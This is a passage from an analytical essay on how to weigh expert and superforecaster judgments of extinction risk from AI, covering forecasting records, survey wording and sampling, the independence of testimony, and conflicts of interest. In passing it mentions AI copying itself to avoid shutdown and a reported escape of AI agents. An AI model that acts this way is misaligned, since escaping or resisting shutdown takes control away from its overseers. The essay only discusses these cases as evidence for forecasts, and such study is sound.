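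The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants had in mind the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the study suggested that the worried participants had little choice, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue from theory. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that it is a bad sign for this argument that it failed to persuade a group of proven forecasters.

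That second reply would be stronger if superforecasters had a track record on questions like this. Their refusal to change their minds is evidence that the argument for danger is weaker than its supporters think, but they may also have been relying on a habit that works for politics and not for this subject.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for cruxes, the questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points. The sceptics said demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 looks like the kind of demonstration they had in mind, though it does not by itself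 settle the METR question.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests.

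| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results are not independent, because the same general progress in language models produced all of them. If they were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but if one trend explains them all, the ratio is closer to that for a single test, between 2 and 4.

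Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on some climate questions. They expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts predicted faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon removal. They may have understood AI better, or experts may tend to expect fast progress in the technologies they study.

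Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy was correlated with their estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, so the tournament has so far given no evidence that better forecasters favor one side of the extinction debate.

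### Newer forecasts

The Institute now surveys a regular group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a prize of $1 million. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

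The panel has been learning from such surprises. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that both groups expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months before, and that the superforecasters had raised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts. The superforecasters, who in 2022 had expected slower progress than the experts, now expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

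Experts and superforecasters were still too cautious in 2026. In a survey that April and May, they predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model that could handle tasks of just over three hours.

The median expert's date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions an old tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year, and 2050 fits this pattern.

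The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel's experts put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The last figure is lower than the 12% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for 2100, but the two panels contain different people, so the difference does not show that anybody became less worried.

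The experts' estimates depend heavily on the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), their median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. People who have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would advance may therefore, by their own reasoning, also be underestimating the danger.

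An AI system matched superforecasters on the Institute's benchmark in July 2026, and in September four leading models gave a median probability of 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, more than twice the experts' figure. But as Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems have succeeded on traditional forecasting questions, and nobody yet knows how quickly their performance declines on unusual ones. Human forecasters have the same gap in their record.

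### The records of named people

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated that progress the most, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. What those leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

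Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who foresaw AI's advances in the subject. He made his prediction in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, who rejects warnings of extinction by 2030, called it "pure fantasy" at the time. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of this difficulty by the end of 2027.

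*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by forecasters who fear that AI could take over, looked extreme to many readers. Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed it described, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts. Its forecasters expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was already earning about $65 billion by then.

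Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he had an interest in finding that sceptics were wrong. But he published the forecasts he got wrong, and most of his comparisons use numbers that anyone can check.

Over a longer period, famous AI researchers have mixed forecasting records. In 2016 Hinton overestimated AI when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, and hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2022 LeCun made the opposite mistake when he said that a model trained only on text, however large, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly.

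Yudkowsky and Christiano, who both worry about extinction, disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. AI reached the gold-medal standard that year, so the likelihood ratio favours Yudkowsky by about two to one. This is modest evidence for his view of AI progress, but it is not evidence about whether alignment is as hard as he thinks.

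Some forecasters have publicly changed their minds and explained what changed, which makes them easier to trust than forecasters who never mention their old forecasts. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that this had probably been true at the time but that AI was now close to the top human level.

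### From forecasting progress to forecasting danger

A good record of forecasting AI progress is relevant to extinction risk because greater AI capability is one of the steps towards extinction. If someone thought the risk was low mainly because AI would stall, and AI then improved faster than they expected, their view deserves less weight. This applies to the superforecasters who thought in 2022 that recent progress was mostly hype, but not to sceptics who, like LeCun, expect very powerful AI and think people will control it.

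Forecasting AI progress well also takes less understanding than it may seem to. Measures of capability are published often and have tended to follow trends, so people can learn to forecast them. But someone could also do well by just extending a trend line, without knowing what aims training gives an AI system or how governments would react to a disaster.

Forecasters who were good at predicting one aspect of AI have been worse at predicting another. In surveys about 2025, the typical forecast was close to the result on most tests of AI ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* identifies one large miss, on a hacking test called Cybench, where the median forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%. The forecasters therefore did worst on a test of a dangerous ability. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters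 overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Public concern affects how governments respond, and any estimate of extinction risk depends partly on that response.

The 2022 tournament suggests the same caution, because there was no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were. This is weak evidence, since only a few of the 38 questions were about AI and the results covered less than three years. If the more accurate forecasters had been consistently more worried, readers would have some reason to prefer the higher estimates. Without such a pattern, they can't use the tournament to choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

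Forecasts of harm itself would be a better test. In the May and June 2026 survey, the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters are not less worried than experts about every AI risk. Both groups think that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035.

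Other questions will have answers sooner. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. Many of the tournament's remaining questions, and most of those the 22 participants chose, will have answers by 2030. Someone who did well on these year after year would have shown skill at forecasting harm from AI, though only harm from which humanity had recovered.

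## Whom surveys of AI experts count, and what they find

Forecasts of harm take years to score, so people usually turn to surveys to learn what experts think about extinction. Each survey's rule about whom to invite is in effect a definition of "expert". Organisers can't check whether thousands of people have the evidence and skill that Ballantyne's definition requires, so they choose people using facts they can look up.

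Surveys differ a good deal in whom they count as an AI expert. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wanted the views of "the best experts", and in 2012 and 2013 sent a questionnaire to four groups they had chosen. Field accepted anyone with a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning or one peer-reviewed paper. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for prominent people "whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult". This criterion selects people partly by reputation, which Goldman distinguishes from expertise. Neither Field nor the Institute required anyone to have studied how AI could cause extinction.

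### The survey of 2,778 researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, conducted in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, several of whom work at the research group AI Impacts, tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people and offered each $50 for about 16 minutes' work. Of these, 2,778 (15%) replied.

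Someone who recently published a paper could be a famous professor or a student with one publication. Respondents had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years.

About 85% of the people invited did not reply, so the results could be misleading if those people held different views. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of respondents and non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Neither gap seems to have changed the results on extinction much, since the median answer was the same for academics and industry researchers, and seniority made little difference.

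The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people worried about AI had no special reason to open it. Only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Campaigners are therefore unlikely to have dominated the survey, but people now cite it on a subject that most respondents had not thought about deeply.

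Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may know little about the non-technical influences on AI's future. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an informed guess.

The survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, but its respondents gave their opinions in 2023. They expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, and AI had solved or helped to solve one within about three. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace wrote that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". Papers published in 2026 still use the 2023 figures for comparison.

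### How the wording changed the answers

Each respondent received one of three questions about the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit. Most of the figures below come from the preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
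|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Since the outcome includes disempowerment, all these figures are closer to estimates of existential catastrophe than of extinction.

The 10% median is too high to be consistent with the others. Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views, and a gap this large between the means would rarely arise by chance. Naming a specific cause apparently made extinction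 seem more likely.

In another question, all respondents were asked to assume that AI would one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" again had a median of 5%, but its mean was only 9%. Respondents may have given it less because they also had to assign probability to good outcomes.

The wording had an even larger effect on predictions about the speed of progress. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close. In a different study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was put. They gave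 much lower numbers after seeing the odds of various rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but their 5% is still not a precise measurement.

The mean in the first row is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 16, 40 and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16%, and the 80% answer alone would account for half of that mean. A journalist could truthfully report either figure as AI researchers' estimate of the risk.

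### Field's survey of 111 people

In 2025 Field tried to find out why experts disagree so much. Most of the people invited had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the conferences that Grace and colleagues used. Field added about 100 doctoral students and about 20 contacts from the networking site LinkedIn. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these average results:

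| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry researchers leaned slightly towards thinking that people overstate the risks, but 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, since people can overstate a risk that still deserves attention.

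Field found that respondents who knew little about AI safety tended to worry less. The pattern is clear when respondents are grouped by their familiarity with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew the concept at least fairly well believed that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, compared with 41% of the rest.

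The pattern was weaker for instrumental convergence. Familiarity with it correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share of respondents who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well. About another 16% knew a little about it.

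### Whether knowledge causes worry

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, many researchers would worry more after studying the subject, and surveys of all researchers understate how worried an informed group would be.

But the worry may have come first and led people to read about AI safety, in which case their knowledge does not show that the worry is justified. Or neither may cause the other. Someone who joins an AI safety fellowship may pick up the other fellows' vocabulary and opinions at the same time.

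Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the larger survey has the same ambiguity. The median estimate was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it.

Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. This is only weak evidence that knowledge does not cause worry. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so Field could have detected only a large effect, and few people would change their view of human extinction after reading for five minutes.

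The sceptics in the eight-week 2023 project are a better test, since studying the question at length barely changed their estimates. But most were superforecasters, and AI researchers might react differently.

A larger experiment could better test whether knowledge of AI safety causes worry. Its organisers would recruit several hundred machine-learning researchers who do not know the field's main ideas, and randomly assign half of them to a course of perhaps 20 hours on the best arguments for danger and the best objections. The other half would take an equally long course on an unrelated subject. Everyone would estimate the probability of extinction before the course, just after it and a year later, and take a test of what they had learned. The organisers would need to pay people to finish, or bored sceptics might drop out and make the course look more persuasive than it was. If knowledge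 causes worry, the first group's estimates should rise relative to the second group's.

Researchers could test whether worry leads people to learn more. They could question new doctoral students every few months for several years and see whether the students' estimates of the risk rise before or after they start reading about AI safety.

Even a clear result would not show that the worry is correct, because a persuasive argument can still be wrong. It would help to add a third group that heard only the arguments for danger. If its members became much more worried than people who also heard the objections, one-sided teaching would explain part of the worry.

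### Counting different people

Whom a survey counts as an expert can change its headline result more than the wording of its questions does. The figures below for linguists and professors come from earlier surveys that Grace and colleagues describe.

| Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 authors of AI papers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | Median 5% |
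| 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 2022 | Whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% agreed |
| 216 computer science professors, 2023 | Where "we will land with AI in the end" | 72% optimistic, 17% pessimistic |
| 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |

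The results vary partly because the questions differ. A professor could be optimistic overall and still put the chance of extinction at 5%, or even 20%. Some of the 59 people at the meeting pointed out that disempowerment need not be a disaster, and one put the chance of extinction itself below 10%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) allows a closer comparison because its question was almost the same as the first one Grace and colleagues asked. The audience at a Harvard University event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The audience was self-selected by interest, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years or more between the surveys.

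AI safety specialists have studied the question, but counting only them leaves out many of the people who have considered the arguments for danger and found them weak, because someone who rejects those arguments is unlikely to make a career of AI safety. Specialists with similar job titles can also hold very different views. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, 15 general specialists in existential risk gave a median of 4.75% for extinction from AI by 2100, about a fifth of the figure from the 2026 meeting. The meeting's question was broader and came more than three years later, but the two sets of organisers had also chosen participants from different circles.

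Staff at leading AI laboratories know the newest systems, but surveys have trouble reaching them. They made up 18% of the experts the Forecasting Research Institute invited to its panel, but only 8% of those who answered. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at leading AI companies and four who had left one. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the laboratory researchers that this automation would lead to explosive progress.

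The laboratory researchers may have been less sceptical because they had seen more, or because people who expect rapid progress choose to work at laboratories. The 25 participants do not represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", and recruited ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts. They also asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which probably made the group more varied.

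For some questions, whom a survey counts makes little difference. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* divides its 339 experts into computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists, and finds only small differences between their forecasts of AI's progress and effects. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often work on existential risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Giving them less weight to correct for this hardly changed the overall results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may also attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

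A survey of a broad panel can also produce an alarming headline if it defines catastrophe broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries, including policy advisers as well as AI researchers, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. For 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they considered, the specialists put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, so Hurricane Katrina would have qualified.

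If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks overlap, so the panel's answers imply a lower figure, but they are still hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the same summer. The median expert in that survey gave at most a one-in-four chance that by 2031 AI would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The 272 specialists could also count severe damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe, which may explain part of the gap.

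### When agreement adds evidence

A warning from one witness with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a listener's estimate from 5% to about 9.5%. If five such witnesses give the same warning independently, the listener can multiply by 2 five times:

1/19 × 2⁵ = 32/19

Odds of 32 to 19 are a probability of 32/51, or about 63%. But if four of the experts are only repeating the fifth, the listener should double the odds only once and stay at 9.5%. If the five rely on three separate sources, the probability is 8/27, or about 30%. The same agreement among five experts can therefore support any of these probabilities, depending on how many separate sources they rely on.

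Witnesses are independent in this sense if, once a listener knows whether the danger is serious, one witness's warning does not help predict another's.

This condition is especially important for large surveys. If 2,778 people each gave a warning with a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, each warning alone would be almost worthless. But if the warnings were independent, their combined ratio would be 1.01²⁷⁷⁸, or about a trillion to one, and a listener who began at 5% would end up practically certain. No survey of opinion could justify such certainty about an event that has never happened. The calculation is wrong because it treats thousands of people who share the same evidence, training and gaps in knowledge as separate sources.

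In an extreme case, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey's question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included reports of what human researchers had said. Their agreement on a figure near 10% therefore adds very little to the opinions they learned from, and counting their answers as 241 independent opinions would be badly misleading.

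### How independent AI researchers are

AI researchers form their opinions more independently of one another than language models do, but nobody has measured by how much. They attend the same few conferences and hear the same famous colleagues. Most of those in the 2023 survey had not thought about the subject in depth, and a researcher who has never examined the arguments may put the risk at 5% because that sounds cautious, or because earlier surveys reported it.

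Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament received a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. A critic of the tournament suspected that the experts had been reluctant to move far from 5%. But the superforecasters received the same list and gave a far lower median, so the list cannot have determined everyone's answer.

A similar complaint followed the 2026 meeting whose participants gave a median of 25%. One reader called the result an echo chamber, because the organisers had invited people partly for their outlook and recommended essays by prominent members of the same circle before asking for opinions. The organisers accepted that they had been selective, but replied that many participants had probably answered before reading the essays. They also thought the answers varied widely.

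Disagreement is some evidence of independence, since people who all copied one source would give the same answer. Answers to the first question of the 2023 survey varied widely. Half of them spanned a range of about 19 percentage points, and many of the rest were far outside it. But answers can also differ because people are guessing. Grace and colleagues note that when respondents differ this much, only a few of them can be close to the truth.

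They add that the average of many poor guesses is sometimes quite accurate. Averaging works when people's errors are unrelated, because guesses that are too high cancel those that are too low. It does not remove an error that everybody shares. If a thousand people read thermometers that all show two degrees too much, their average will be about two degrees too high, and asking another thousand will not help. AI researchers shared an error of this kind when they underestimated how quickly AI would learn mathematics.

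### What "most experts believe" can mean

When opinions vary widely, whether "most experts" are worried depends on how high a probability counts as worry. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, but only 38% gave at least 10%. Campaigners can therefore say that most AI researchers see a real chance of disaster, while opponents can use the same answers to say that most put the chance below one in ten.

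About 68% of the survey's respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. When asked about other people's concerns over future risks from AI, 55% of respondents attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

A bare majority of warnings may not even be a reason to worry more. Take five independent witnesses, each of whom would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger is serious and 0.4 if it is not. If three warn and two do not, the combined likelihood ratio is

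2³ × (1/3)² = 8/9

and the listener's estimate falls slightly, from 5% to about 4.5%. Such witnesses often give false alarms, so two out of five would warn on average even if there were no serious danger, and four out of five if there were. Three warnings fall midway between. If four of the five warned, the estimate would rise to about 22%. A listener therefore needs to know how many experts would have warned anyway, as well as how many did.

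Claims of consensus tend to leave out these complications. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) refers to "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address. It cites the 2023 statement on extinction, individual warnings from Bengio and others, and the 38% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But 38% is a minority, and respondents were answering on the assumption that AI would eventually outperform people at every task. The individual warnings show that some eminent people are worried, but they don't establish how many of their colleagues agree.

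The same survey better supports a more modest claim, that AI researchers had come to agree more about what to do without settling how likely disaster was. 70% of respondents said society should prioritise research on reducing the risks of AI more than it did at the time, up from 49% in 2016. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years.

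## Money, loyalty and self-selection as reasons to discount an expert

Averaging survey answers gives every respondent the same weight, but people often have reasons to trust one expert less than another. In the debate about extinction from AI, critics most often point to money, loyalty and self-selection. An expert may profit from a particular answer, belong to a group that expects it, or have taken the job because they already believed it. Any of these can justify giving someone's testimony less weight, but none can make an argument invalid. For example, Huang's objection to Hinton's estimate is no weaker because his company sells the chips that AI developers need.

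### What each ground shows

A financial interest makes someone more likely to say a thing whether or not it is true. Take again a witness who would warn with probability 0.8 if a danger is serious and 0.4 if it is not. Suppose this witness now profits from warnings, and so also warns in half of the cases where they would otherwise have stayed silent. The probabilities become

0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 if the danger is serious

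0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 if it is not

and the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3. A warning now raises a listener's estimate from 5% to about 6.3%, instead of 9.5%. Someone who hears a biased warning and concludes that the danger is smaller than they had thought is making a mistake, because a bias towards warning is not evidence of safety.

Loyalty matters mostly because it makes the opinions within a group less independent. People who disagree with their group may lose friends, standing or work, so agreement among ten members may be little more evidence than the opinion of one. This doesn't show that the group is wrong, since astronomers are also a close community and are right that the Earth orbits the Sun.

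Loyalty can also keep people quiet. The essay *What just happened?* criticises the AI safety community for hardly ever challenging AI companies until recently. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, makes a similar complaint in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). He sees a real risk that many people in AI safety are "too cozy with AI companies". If he is right, some of them may have been more worried than they said in public.

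Self-selection can mislead even when everyone is honest and nobody feels any pressure. A student who concludes that AI could kill everyone may well become an AI safety researcher. Their worry then came before anything they learned on the job, so the share of AI safety researchers who are worried partly reflects who chose to enter the field. But the student may have had good reasons, and years of later work could have changed their mind. Self-selection can also make a group seem calmer, as it would if the most frightened employees resigned from AI companies.

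### The charge that warnings are marketing

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes and rejects several versions of the charge that warnings about extinction serve AI companies' interests. In one version, the warnings advertise AI, because a product capable of killing everyone must also be capable of helping a business. In another, they draw newspaper coverage away from plagiarism and AI's water use.

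In May 2026, LeCun advised people not to listen to chief executives because they have a "vested interest in propping up the power of the products they ...", Fortune (2026) reported. He was talking mainly about forecasts of job losses. Huang accused executives who make such forecasts of having a "God complex" and said they were making it harder for the industry to hire.

Amodei replied in a Bloomberg interview that June, quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). He said that he discusses remedies, such as tax policy, in every interview, but that three-second clips on social media make his warnings look like a stunt. He also said that "no doom is coming", but that people should see the change coming and that he was still worried. The exchange was about employment, so those words do not withdraw his 25% estimate of things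 going really badly. His reply does not fully answer the charge, because a company can profit from a warning that comes with remedies.

Alexander has better evidence. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before Amodei worked in technology, Amodei debated Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the danger from superintelligence, in an exchange that runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he worked mainly on safety. He cannot have invented the fear to sell products he did not yet have. This history also counts against Ball's claim that extinction is a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", since people outside the industry were telling it years earlier.

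But the same evidence of Amodei's sincerity gives listeners a different reason to discount what he says. The stronger the evidence that he was already worried in 2013, the more likely it is that he founded Anthropic because of that worry, and that his worry now owes little to what he has seen there. Listeners could reasonably ask him what he has seen since 2013 that would also alarm someone who didn't already share his opinion.

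Alexander also argues that experts outside the large companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. The share was similar in the 2023 survey. Most of these researchers have no AI company to promote, so marketing cannot explain most of the worry, though it could explain why some executives talk about the risk so often.

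*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that whether talk of danger is profitable is weak evidence of how far to trust chief executives and hardly any evidence about the danger itself. But the page also cites a Nobel laureate and a steady trickle of whistleblowers, and readers have to weigh their testimony like any other.

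### The charge that warnings are a route to favourable rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, for example by supporting licences that only large companies can afford. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru accuses AI companies of "a ploy for regulatory capture" in an interview with Goodman (2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). She would rather hold them liable under existing laws. A critic on the blog fromjason.xyz complains that the Center for AI Safety's members lobby for laws that "conveniently resemble" what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic want.

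In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how such alliances can form without anyone planning them. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. Andreessen has applied the comparison to AI. This explanation is more plausible than a conspiracy because it does not require the Baptists to be insincere. But the bootleggers' profits did not affect whether alcohol was harmful.

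Political spending is a better guide than speeches to what companies want. Meta and OpenAI both back super PACs, American political funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections, that favor few restrictions on AI. *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, shows the scale of this spending. OpenAI's support for such a fund suggests that its warnings are not mainly a plan to obtain regulation.

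The charge fits Anthropic better, and the super PACs say that the rules AI safety advocates support would favour the company. Alexander again replies by pointing to dates. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley as OpenAI's adviser on policy and ethics, and Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley remembers that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This account comes from someone Amodei hired, but it suggests that Amodei was interested in coordination before Anthropic existed. A rule that someone proposes for honest reasons can still favour them, so critics should examine the rule itself, including whether smaller companies could comply with it.

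The charge is weakest against campaigners who want to stop the companies. In *Superintelligent AI*, the British nonprofit ControlAI calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. A ban might protect the companies' existing products from stronger rivals, but it would also end their most ambitious work.

### What other people stand to gain

The same questions apply to people who reassure the public. Huang's company, Nvidia, depends on demand for AI chips, and governments can reduce that demand quickly. After China's internet regulator urged companies to suspend orders for Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, Nvidia was reportedly halting production, according to AI Safety Newsletter. A treaty that slowed the training of powerful AI could cost Nvidia far more.

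LeCun now has his own company, AMI Labs, which is building world models for industry, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. These systems learn how the world works from video and spatial data, not only from text. Alexander puts the company's value at $3 billion. It competes for money and staff with the makers of large language models. LeCun thinks those models will never reason and plan as people do, according to Fortune (2025). He gains if investors agree with him, and he could lose if governments restrict all advanced AI.

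However, LeCun did not adopt his view to promote AMI Labs. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he called the threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023, before he founded the company. Alexander defends Amodei in the same way, but the defence is slightly weaker for LeCun because he already worked for an AI developer, Meta. Meta was starting to publish language models for others to download and run, which strict safety rules might have prevented. Both men seem to have founded companies because of what they believed, which makes it less likely that either is lying but does not help anyone decide which of them is right.

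Some people who offer reassurance about AI risk have less obvious interests. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, works at Inria, a French public research institute. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. He apparently has no product to sell, but he has a reputation at stake, as most experts do, because he has argued since 2019 that the label "artificial intelligence" would cause hysteria.

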